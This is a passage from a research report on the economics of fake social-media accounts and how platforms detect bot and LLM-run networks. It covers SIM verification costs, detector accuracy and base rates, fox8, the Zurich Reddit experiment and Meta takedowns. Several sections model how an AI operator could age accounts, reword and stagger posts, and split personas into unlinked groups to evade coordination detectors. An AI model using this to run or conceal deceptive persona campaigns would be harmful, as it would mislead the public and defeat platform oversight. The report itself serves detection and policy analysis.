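- **Network access:** accounts that share a few internet addresses are easy to link, so the operator has to pay for more addresses.
- **Persona upkeep:** a believable account needs a photograph, a history of posts and a record of what it has told people.
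- **Model use:** each post and reply takes computing power.

Verifying 10,000 accounts would cost $100, and running them would cost another $500 a day at the invented rate of 5 cents per account from the earlier upkeep example. An AI that needs only a burst of apparent support could also buy fake activity without opening accounts. A 2022 study that Dek co-authored found that about €10 bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post.

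### Accounts kept in storage

An operator can open accounts well before it needs them. In August 2026, Meta reported that it had disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing. Somebody had used software to create them in bursts, and Meta thinks they were then stored so that they would look old and legitimate. Meta thinks it most likely that one group makes such accounts and another uses them, though a single operator may have done both. Meta acted under its rules against fraud and scams, and did not link the accounts to a political campaign.

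At the average price of $0.08 for a Meta account, 575,000 verifications would cost $46,000. Meta did not give the cost of the accounts, so whoever made them may have paid more or less. In the example above, this many accounts would supply 1,000 replacements a day for 575 days.

Silent accounts are hard to find because most detectors judge accounts by what they do. An account that posts nothing and befriends nobody has no writing, posting times or friendships to analyse. Meta had to look instead at the accounts' registrations, which differed from those of ordinary users, and their names, which looked machine-made. One name was an unpronounceable string of two Hindi consonants, each repeated three times.

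A language model would avoid that mistake, because it can produce many plausible Hindi names. It would not automatically remove other traces, such as a burst of registrations that share technical features. Meta's case therefore suggests that sign-up records remain useful, but it doesn't show how many better-made accounts are still being held for later use.

Ageing accounts costs much more if platforms are good at detecting silent ones. Suppose the AI wants every account to be 30 days old before use. If stored accounts lasted ten days on average, as active ones do in the example, 5% would survive the wait, and the AI would have to open about 20,000 accounts a day to get 1,000 usable ones. At $0.10 each, that would cost about $2,000 a day. If stored accounts lasted 300 days on average because they were silent, 90% would survive, and the cost would be about $111 a day.

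An account stored unused for a year looks old, but it has no friends or readers, and therefore no influence, until somebody starts to use it.

### SIM rules and police raids

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Their evidence is a comparison between countries, which can also differ in other ways that affect the price.

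Raising SIM prices alone may do little to make fake accounts more expensive, because vendors reuse their cards. Dek says that one SIM can serve hundreds of platforms, and that verifications for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram cover most of its cost. If a SIM costs $5 and yields 500 verifications (invented figures), it adds one cent to the cost of each, and doubling its price adds another cent. Identity rules could have a larger effect if they limit how many SIMs a vendor can get.

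Russia took a more direct approach and banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties. By September 2025, vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The Russian price of $0.08 predates that suspension.

In April 2025, the UK government announced that possessing or supplying a SIM farm without a legitimate reason would become an offence. Courts in Scotland and Northern Ireland could fine offenders £5,000, while those in England and Wales would have no upper limit (*Major step for fraud prevention with landmark ban on SIM farms*). The bill creating the offence covered devices that can use five or more SIM cards, according to the trade body techUK (*The Crime and Policing Bill Explained*). It became law as the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April 2026. The government had said that the ban would start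 six months later, which would be 29 October 2026. The Home Office published guidance for police and the public in July 2026 (*Possession and supply of SIM farms*).

The ban targets the physical SIMs that work best for opening accounts, so it could make British numbers scarcer or less reliable. But it applies only to equipment in the UK. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi-card SIM farms again* reports doubts about its effect on scam calls, since many are thought to come from abroad. Similarly, an operator who loses access to British numbers can open Facebook accounts with foreign ones and still address British readers. The ban might have more effect on WhatsApp, where a foreign number is visible.

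From 18 January 2027, Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, will also require limits on how many messages people can send from pay-as-you-go SIMs, according to PYMNTS's *Ofcom Announces New Rules to Combat Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026). These limits should hinder mass scam texts but are unlikely to do much about fake accounts, because a SIM used for verification mainly receives messages.

Police have also closed down suppliers. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports that in October 2025, authorities in Austria, Estonia and Latvia arrested seven people and took down five servers in an operation against a service that sold phone numbers to criminals. According to CyberScoop, the authorities also seized 1,200 devices containing 40,000 active SIM cards. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*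 reports that over 49 million accounts were linked to the service. That is about 1,200 accounts for each seized card, although the service had probably used and discarded other cards.

The *Science* study's data end in July 2025, so it can't show whether the raid or the British ban changed prices. Reuters' figures from December 2025 are close to the study's averages, at 20 to 30 cents for the US and around $5 for Japan. But they may come largely from the same data, so they are weak evidence that the raid had no lasting effect. The Cambridge team proposes using its index to follow the British ban once it takes effect.

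### Moltbook, a network with almost no barrier

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows what can happen when registration costs almost nothing. The security company Wiz examined the site's exposed database a few days later, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents and could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

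The ratio of 88 to 1, which news reports often repeat, is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner ran. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher behind the report, said he had directed his own AI agent to register a million users (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). Huamani does not say whether the 1.5 million includes them. If it does, two-thirds of the total came from one security test.

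Most registered agents also never took part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) followed the site until 6 October 2026 and counted about 185,000 agents that had ever posted or commented, 12% of the number registered. The choice of agents to count changes the ratio by a factor of eight:

| Agents counted | Number | Agents per owner, with 17,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| All registered | 1.5 million | 88 |
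| Registered, without Nagli's million if the total includes it | 0.5 million | 29 |
| Ever posted or commented | 185,000 | 11 |

The last row is a rough estimate because it divides the number of agents active over eight months by the number of owners Wiz found in the first week.

The number of owners is also uncertain, because each "owner" is an account on X and may not be a separate person. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts and found that 31% had no followers. Another 7% had usernames typical of automatic registration. Some of these accounts may belong to people who rarely use X, but others may be one person's extra accounts, which would make the true number of agents per person higher. Verifications for 17,000 owner accounts would cost about $1,700 at the Cambridge index's average price for X.

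The share of active agents that show signs of common control depends on the test. *The Moltbook Illusion* grouped 22,020 early agents by name and found that 31% shared a base name with at least two others. The largest group had 167 agents. This may overstate common control, because unrelated owners could easily choose the same name, such as "Gpt". *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.7% of 27,270 agents showed at least one of four other signs: identical posts, matching hours of activity, numbered names or replies to themselves.

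## Can platforms tell an account run by a language model from a person?

A platform can still remove an account after it opens. Each removal shortens the average account life, *L*, which raises the operator's upkeep. To remove accounts one at a time, though, the platform needs a detector that can determine from a single account whether a person or a program runs it.

The oldest detectors use profiles and the timing of posts. A week-old account with no photo that follows 2,000 people and posts every ten minutes is probably automated. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also measures how regular an account's activity is. It represents the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and compresses the string with ordinary file-compression software. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than a varied one of the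 same length, which suggests that a program is following a routine.

Other detectors examine the text of posts. Early ones looked for repeated phrases and a small vocabulary. Some newer ones use a language model to estimate how predictable each word is, because machine-written text tends to contain fewer surprising words than human writing.

A graph neural network also uses the account's connections. It describes every account as a list of numbers drawn from its profile and posts, then blends each list with those of connected accounts, usually more than once, so that the final list also reflects what those accounts are like. A last step, learned from labelled examples, turns that list into a probability that the account is a bot. SybilRank, by contrast, used only the pattern of friendships. Training a graph neural network takes a lot of data, and *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*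 (2026) describes two Twitter collections that researchers use for this. TwiBot-20 covers 229,573 users, and TwiBot-22 has close to a million labelled accounts and the links between them.

Only the platform can see when people log in and from which devices and internet addresses. Outside researchers have to work from what an account shows in public.

The best-known outside tool was Botometer, which scored Twitter accounts from 0 (like a person) to 5 (like a bot). It used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and connections (Yang and Menczer, 2023, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*). It learned from accounts that people had labelled, and it combined the votes of many decision trees, each of which applied a series of yes-or-no tests. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of the field, ranked it the most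 accurate public tool among those compared. In independent tests, its accuracy was above 80% on almost all data and above 95% on some easier tasks, but it fell on kinds of account missing from its training data.

### Why a 95% accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Real people far outnumber bots on most networks, so a detector that misclassifies even a small share of people produces many false alarms. Suppose a network has 10,000 accounts and 5% of them are bots. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of each group catches 475 of the 500 bots. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 real people, which is another 475, so half of the accounts it flags belong to real people.

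In general, let *p* be the share of accounts that are false, *s* the share of false accounts that the detector catches (its sensitivity, or recall) and *t* the share of real people it correctly leaves alone (its specificity). The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t))

The table applies this formula to 10,000 accounts, with a detector that catches 95% of the false ones.

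| Share of accounts that are false | Specificity | False accounts flagged | Real people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 5% | 99% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The first row resembles a typical research test, with about as many bots as people. The second is closer to a real network, if Twitter's estimate was right. While Elon Musk was negotiating to buy the company, Twitter claimed that bots made up less than 5% of the users it earned money from, but Musk claimed a much higher figure.

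A platform can spare more real people by flagging only the most suspicious accounts, but it misses more of the fake ones. It can also ask flagged users to prove that they are human instead of banning them, which does less harm to people flagged by mistake.

When researchers use a detector to count bots, some of the "bots" they count are people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser criticised this practice in 2020, and found that a single tool's results can vary over time as an account's activity changes. A platform that checks everyone repeatedly could therefore flag different people each time. If a detector with 99% specificity, which wrongly flags 1% of real users per check, ran every day and its mistakes fell on people at random each time, it would wrongly flag 26% of real users at least once in 30 days. The true share would be lower, because some people look suspicious every day and most never do,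 but it would still be higher than 1%.

### Why simple questions did well on benchmarks

Before language models made detection harder, published detectors often scored close to 100% on standard benchmarks of labelled accounts. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, showed that much of this success came from how researchers had gathered the accounts. On one of the most widely used benchmarks, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had used the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters that had collected people who tweeted that word.

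Other benchmarks had similar shortcuts. In TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best published detector. Its developers had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account as human. In a benchmark from 2011, an account's creation date was an important clue, probably because the researchers had collected spam accounts that were new at the time.

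A detector that has learned such a shortcut should fail on accounts gathered in another way. Hays and colleagues trained a detector on all but one of their benchmarks and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the detector's success rates on bots and on people and is 50% for guessing. With TwiBot-20 left out, balanced accuracy was 78% on the training benchmarks and 55% on TwiBot-20. The detector did well on only a few of the omitted benchmarks, and those shared accounts or collection methods with the others.

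The labels are also doubtful. In most of these collections, people labeled the accounts by eye, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to judge an account to be a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on such labels can learn the annotators' prejudices along with real signs of automation.

### How fox8 got past Botometer

The fox8 network of 2023 shows how hard it may be to tell from a single account whether a language model runs it. Yang and Menczer searched about seven months of tweets for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found it in 12,226 posts by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites, and Yang and Menczer found the 1,140 members of fox8 by searching for every account that did so.

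These accounts looked ordinary individually. They averaged 74 followers and about 150 posts, mixed original posts with replies and reposts, and sometimes showed selfies the operator had copied from elsewhere. Most were more than seven years old. Botometer gave nearly all of them human-like scores.

Tools designed to recognise AI-written text did little better. GPTZero gave near-zero probabilities of AI authorship even to posts in which the language model had called itself an AI. A classifier from OpenAI was more promising. When Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's posts, they could separate the fox8 accounts from an equal number of human ones fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

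They then tried the same method on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 of them (41%). When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many had just one or two very short eligible posts, and the classifier gave high scores to phrases as common as "thank you" and "amen". Nearly all of the highest-scoring accounts therefore appeared to be false positives, although the method had seemed to work well on a set that was half bots.

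Fox8 was unusually easy to detect because its operator's carelessness exposed the accounts as a group. Yang and Menczer expected other operators to be more careful, so the networks that researchers find through such mistakes probably underrepresent the carefully run ones.

*What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) tested whether language models could disguise bots by altering their posts and connections in the TwiBot-20 dataset. The changes cut the accuracy of two existing detectors by 10.9% and 7.7% on average. An ensemble of detectors built on language models lost only 2.3%, so language models can also help detect bots.

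In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a simulated network in which bots run by language models post and comment among accounts taken from real people. They simulated the bots because people could no longer label convincing bots reliably, and because ethical rules restrict the release of disguised bots on real networks. In a simulation, the researchers know which accounts are bots because they made them. Detectors that worked on older bots did worse on the resulting dataset, BotSim-24.

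### TRACE-Bot's 98% accuracy

By April 2026, researchers had designed detectors for accounts run by language models. TRACE-Bot, from Wang and colleagues, uses an account's profile, its sequence of posts, reposts and replies, and the scores that two AI-text detectors give its posts. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, processes the profile's text. Another component processes the numbers, and a final one combines both outputs to classify the account.

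Wang and colleagues compared it with 11 older detectors on BotSim-24 and on the fox8 accounts with matching human accounts. The table gives the accuracy of six of the systems.

| Detector | Main evidence | Fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | Sequence of actions | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| LMBot | Text and connections | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| BotMoE | Profile, text and connections | 93.2% | 66.3% |
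| BotRGCN (best version on fox8) | Connections and other data | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| CACL | Connections and other data | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, actions and text | 98.5% | 97.5% |

Most of the older detectors, including several graph neural networks, performed much worse on BotSim-24. CACL, also a graph network, did not, so connections may still be useful evidence.

TRACE-Bot's scores are consistent with missing three of 228 bots and flagging four of 228 people in a fox8 test, and missing one of 200 bots and flagging nine of 200 people in a BotSim-24 test. If 5% of accounts were bots and these error rates held, 75% of the accounts it flagged would be bots at the fox8 rates and 54% at the BotSim-24 rates. Banning every flagged account would then remove about one person for every three bots in the first case, and nearly one for every bot in the second.

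There is also reason to doubt that the error rates would hold on a live network. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the data to see which ones mattered:

| Data given to TRACE-Bot | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Detection from the profile alone worked as well as the full system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24. This is worrying because the profile is the easiest part of an account for a language model to invent. All the fox8 bots came from one network, and many of their profiles mentioned cryptocurrency. The human accounts came from collections that researchers had made years earlier for other purposes. A detector could score well by learning what fox8 profiles looked like, much as the older detectors learned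 the word "earthquake".

Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (August 2026) give a more general warning in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a review that screened 1,048 studies and examined 215 closely. They advise caution about detectors with accuracies above 98%, because closely related accounts can end up in both the training and test data. A detector may then recognise one network of bots but be poor at recognising bots in general. The review covers work from 2019 to 2024, so it does not assess TRACE-Bot, but Wang and colleagues split the fox8 accounts at random, which put members of the same network in both the training and test data.

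The TRACE-Bot paper also acknowledges that it used only English-language Twitter data and did not properly test the detector on older, scripted bots. Training TRACE-Bot on the fox8 accounts and testing it on an unrelated network would be a much better test of its value to a platform than another random split of the same accounts.

### People and software against bots that adapt

The bots in these collections don't change after researchers record them, but a live operator can react when a platform removes accounts. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied bots that had learned to react through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to rewards and penalties. The bots received rewards for winning followers and shifting opinion towards a chosen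 view, and a penalty when a detector suspended an account.

The experiment ran on a private network that resembled Twitter. It had 80 bots in four campaigns on US policy and food safety, including one for a wealth tax. Each campaign started with five active accounts and had 15 in reserve to replace any that were suspended. The researchers recruited 225 Americans for five days, but only 86 participated actively. Every day, the researchers asked participants which accounts they suspected, but didn't tell them whether they were right.

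The participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and they got no better at spotting bots over the five days. But accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of the accounts with one report and 86% of those with exactly four, though only seven accounts had four.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Share of bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' reports, weighted by each person's record | 64.5% | 67.2% | 51.3% |
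| Best existing detector, with no training on this network | 55.8% | 56.4% | 60.0% |
| Best combination of detectors, after training on this network | 77.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| The same combination with participants' reports | 79.5% | 87.1% | 67.5% |

The existing detectors did little better than guessing, and some did worse. One labelled every account a bot. They did much better after training on labelled accounts from the experiment, but a real platform would have such labels only after it had identified part of the campaign.

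People and software also tended to suspect different accounts, which explains why combining them helped, though accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points higher than with software alone. User reports may be more useful for keeping a detector up to date. When La Gatta and colleagues retrained detectors on accounts that participants had reported, performance usually improved, by up to 20% in one case, although it sometimes fell in the first few days.

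These scores also come from a test with a much higher share of bots than a real network has. They are consistent with a comparison of the 80 bots with the 86 active participants, in which the best combination caught 54 bots and wrongly flagged eight people. If 5% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, only 28% of the accounts this combination flagged would be bots. With the participants' reports alone, only 10% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

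The experiment may overestimate how well people detect bots, because participants knew they were looking for bots and could earn a bonus for finding them. But people on a real network have months to notice that something is wrong with an account. The bots mainly learned when to post, whom to follow and what attitude to express, so the results are weaker evidence about personas that hold long conversations.

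### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

One test on unsuspecting users took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the invented personas.

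The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who sent them a notice as "part of a disclosure step" in the study, according to Ho (2025). The moderators made the notice public on 26 April 2025. Some readers may have suspected the experiment, but neither they nor the moderators had exposed it in the four months it ran.

The case provides less evidence about Reddit's automatic defences. The best measure of those would be the share of the accounts that Reddit stopped by itself before the disclosure, but the public argument was mostly about ethics. Enough accounts survived long enough to post 1,700 comments. The researchers also read each comment before it was posted, to keep out harmful ones, so this was not a trial of an AI working alone. A few dozen accounts in one forum are also harder to notice than the thousands that a large campaign might use.

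The main ethical objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethics professor quoted in the University of Lucerne's *Secret 'AI' experiment* (2025), criticised the researchers for failing to inform the people involved adequately or obtain their explicit consent. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was "no question" that the experiment was unethical. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" and announced legal demands against the researchers.

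The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. But they argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

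### Devices and behaviour as evidence

Platforms can plausibly argue that they have better evidence than a post's text, such as the technical and behavioural signals that WhatsApp says it uses. A language model can give a thousand personas different voices, but this does not give them a thousand phones or home internet connections. The shared devices in the fraud network that Meta removed show that such evidence can work.

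Outsiders can check part of the claim about behaviour, because posts, replies and their timing are often public, but the results so far are mixed. Using only the sequence of actions, TRACE-Bot was 88% accurate on the real fox8 accounts but 55% accurate, close to guessing, on the simulated ones in BotSim-24. Platforms have more detailed records, such as when users log in and what they read without responding. Outside checks have also become harder. Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that they might be unable to repeat their own study, because Twitter had ended free access to its data for researchers.

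Outsiders have almost no way to check the claim about devices, because platforms publish neither the data nor the tools. Hays and colleagues point out that platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots they have. Platforms also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a published list of signals would help operators avoid detection. But the cases platforms choose to describe are ones where they caught someone, so outsiders can't use them to work out what share of false accounts the platforms miss.

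To measure that share, researchers would have to plant accounts and count how many the platform removes, as Boshmaf's team did on Facebook in 2011. A new trial with current language models would test the platform's whole defence, including the signals outsiders cannot see. The trial could avoid the main objections to the Zurich experiment if the platform agreed to it and the accounts talked only to volunteers. However, volunteers would probably be more suspicious than ordinary users.

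## What do takedowns of coordinated networks achieve?

Accounts that look ordinary individually may look very unusual as a group. Each of the fox8 bots passed Botometer, and Yang and Menczer first noticed them only because some of their posts revealed that an AI had written them. As a group, the accounts stood out because they kept linking to the same three websites. Platforms search for such groups and remove the whole network at once, which they call a takedown.

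Meta's main target is coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), which it defines as networks of accounts and Pages that work together to mislead people by using false identities. The rule covers how the operators behave, not what they post, so a network of invented people breaks it even if every post is true. *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020), by Facebook's head of security policy, describes a lesser category, "inauthentic behavior", for deception that falls short of CIB.

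*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) explains that researchers moved from judging individual accounts to judging networks because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with ones that people run. A test for automation misses the accounts run by people, but both kinds may show signs that they work for the same campaign. Taking down a whole network also hurts its operator more than removing the same number of accounts separately, because no surviving accounts are left to befriend and promote the replacements.

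### How investigators link accounts

The usual method follows a general scheme by Pacheco and co-authors:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people seldom share, such as posting the same text, posting the same link within an hour, or logging in from the same device.
2. Compare every pair of accounts, and link two accounts if they match more often than chance would explain.
3. Discard the weak links and look for clusters among the rest.
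4. Investigate each cluster by hand to find out who runs it and whether it has an innocent explanation.

The third step matters because a large network contains so many pairs of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if innocent pairs match by chance one time in a million, 500,000 of them will match. Requiring two independent matches reduces the expected number of innocent pairs to less than one. But real matches are seldom independent. For example, thousands of football fans post the same clip within a minute of a goal, and they do it again after the next one.

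Busy accounts also match more often simply because they post more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis correct for this by dividing the number of matching posts by the geometric mean of the two accounts' output:

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here *c* is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts by each account. If two news channels publish 4,000 posts each and have 100 matching pairs, their link has a weight of 0.025. Two campaign channels with 200 posts each and 50 matching pairs have a link weight of 0.25, which is ten times as high even though they have half as many matching pairs. Without this correction, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaign, because outlets that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

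### Which links remain when an AI varies the text

Most of these methods were developed on campaigns that copied and pasted messages. To test how well they detect campaigns that use language models, Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where a channel broadcasts to its subscribers. The messages dated from March to August 2025, and the channels covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers then added fake channels to the data, so they knew which ones belonged to a campaign.

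Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. As cover, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, imitating the voice of a real one. It also wrote up to four more that pushed an invented story, such as that a new humanitarian corridor would soon open. The 20 kinds of campaign differed in wording, timing and use of links, and the team generated each kind three times.

Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%.

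| What the detector compares | Campaign it handles well | Score | Campaign it handles worse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 100% | Each channel rewrites the text | 36–53% |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 95–97% | Posts spread over six hours | 42–54% |
| Shared web links | Posts carry the same link | 100% | Posts carry no link | no better than chance |
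| Similar wording | Rewrites of a story with distinctive names | 86–93% | Rewrites of a vague story | 74–80% |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 100% | One campaign post a day, vague story | 87–94% |

An AI can easily remove the links in the first three rows by rewording its posts, staggering them and leaving out web addresses. Shared meaning is harder to remove, because a campaign's personas have to push the same message even if they differ in every word. The detector in the last row turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares those lists, so it can match a post with its own translation. Campaigns that wrote half in Russian and half in English were as easy to find as campaigns in one language.

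The scores of 87% and 94% for quiet campaigns overstate how well the detector picks out fake channels. Of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious, on average at most one belonged to the campaign. Some real channels resembled each other even more than the fake ones did. In the quiet campaign whose posts imitated each channel's own voice, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels to catch eight in ten of the fake ones. That is about 32 of the 195 real channels, so only a fifth of the flagged channels would be fake. Against the louder campaigns, it caught eight in ten while flagging at most 0.3% of real channels.

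The detectors also wrongly flagged some political groups much more often than others. In the search for that quiet campaign, the detector flagged 30% of the channels that offer alternative takes on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector based on similar wording had a different bias, and flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the war of June 2025. Some of these groups are tiny (there were eight Israeli channels), so the exact percentages are not very informative. But a platform that acted on such flags would silence some political communities much more than others, mostly those whose members relay the same sources.

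Detection still limits a campaign that stays quiet to avoid it. If ten channels each cut their campaign posts from four a day to one, the campaign publishes 10 posts a day instead of 40, and the operator needs 40 channels in total to get back to 40 posts. Pressure on coordination therefore increases the need for identities, which sign-up costs and identity checks could limit. Forty quiet channels may also be easier to detect than ten, because each channel's suspicion score adds up its five strongest links and a larger campaign offers more candidates for those five, but this is untested.

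Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. Even similarity of meaning scored about 60%, mainly because the simulated channels were around 40 times more alike than real ones. A smaller cause was that the fake channels published more cover posts than in the first test. The result partly reflects the limits of simulation, but real crowds may also start to look coordinated if ordinary people let AI write more of their posts.

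A successful campaign is also harder to distinguish from its audience. When simulated channels could read the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them repeated its story in their own words, and the detector wrongly flagged several of these as part of the campaign. A real platform would have the same trouble telling a campaign's accounts from people who had come to agree with it.

The test differs from real conditions in ways that could favor either side. The fake channels were new, whereas real operators often use aged accounts. But the detectors had only public messages, with no data on devices or internet addresses. They also did not use writing style, although the researchers could tell their model's simulated posts from real ones with a score of 96%.

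### AI agents that promote one another

Personas in a campaign also follow each other and share and praise each other's posts to make the message look popular. This leaves links between the accounts that rewording the posts cannot remove. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this happens when nobody tells the AI agents how to coordinate. They simulated a network of 40 ordinary agents and 10 campaign agents, which were instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag.

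The simulation had three versions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they met every five rounds to review how their posts had done and agree on a strategy. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
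| Possible links between campaign agents that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (ordinary agents: 0.61–0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

The campaign agents did not know who their teammates were, but 82% of their re-shares were of teammates' posts, compared with about 18% if they had chosen at random. They could presumably recognise these posts by the hashtag. Giving agents a list of their teammates improved coordination nearly as much as regular meetings did. An AI that runs many instances of itself could easily supply such a list.

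The behaviour that won the campaign more attention also made it easier to spot. Re-shares by ordinary agents rose by 59% from the first version to the last, while the campaign agents became more alike and more tightly connected. All 50 agents ran on the same language model, so the campaign agents' shared goal, rather than the model alone, probably explains why they resembled each other so much more than the other agents did.

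These agents had no reason to hide, however, because nobody tried to detect them. To avoid detection, an operator could tell its personas to ignore one another, but it would then lose the extra re-shares. Neither study measures how much reach an operator loses by hiding its network, though this would be useful to know.

The number of possible links between personas also grows much faster than the number of personas. Ten personas form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. Any pair could expose the network by sharing a device or an unusual argument. An operator could split the 1,000 personas into 100 groups of ten that have nothing in common, which leaves only 4,500 pairs that could be linked. But the groups could no longer promote one another, and each would need its own devices and connections. Some operators already separate their personas this way. Meta describes an Iranian network aimed at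 Azerbaijan that used separate operators and devices for each of its invented news brands.

### Meta's takedowns in the first half of 2026

Meta found some form of generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) network in its August 2026 threat report. Some operators used it only to make profile photos, while others automated the production of text, images and video. This had been much less common a year earlier. Meta also found what it calls "full-stack synthetic personas", invented people with a face, a biography, research articles and videos in which they talk to the camera.

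The table lists seven of the networks. Followers are accounts that followed at least one of a network's Pages or Instagram accounts, and the two figures may overlap.

| Origin and target | Accounts removed | Pages and groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, aimed at eight countries | 1,259 | 4 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and seven African countries | 14 | 24 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
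| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | none | none | 79,400 |
| Russia, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 16 | 25 | 64,600 | none |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | 6 | 4 | 15,200 | none |
| Russia, aimed mainly at France | 15 | 9 | 200 | 200 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at ten countries | 88 | none | none | 500 |

The network from Israel most resembles the AI crowds people worry about. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and thinks the network was a commercial operation working for several clients. The operators set up Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. They also ran automated accounts, connected to an AI model, that wrote comments to fit each post. The comments were meant to make the main accounts look popular and bring them more readers. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".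 They spent only about $100 on advertising.

Verifying 1,259 replacement accounts would cost about $120 at the average prices in the Cambridge index. The 248,000 Instagram followers would be much harder to replace if they were real people, but some may have been fake accounts, and following an account doesn't necessarily mean being persuaded by it. Still, the operator mainly lost its audience in the takedown, since the accounts were worth almost nothing.

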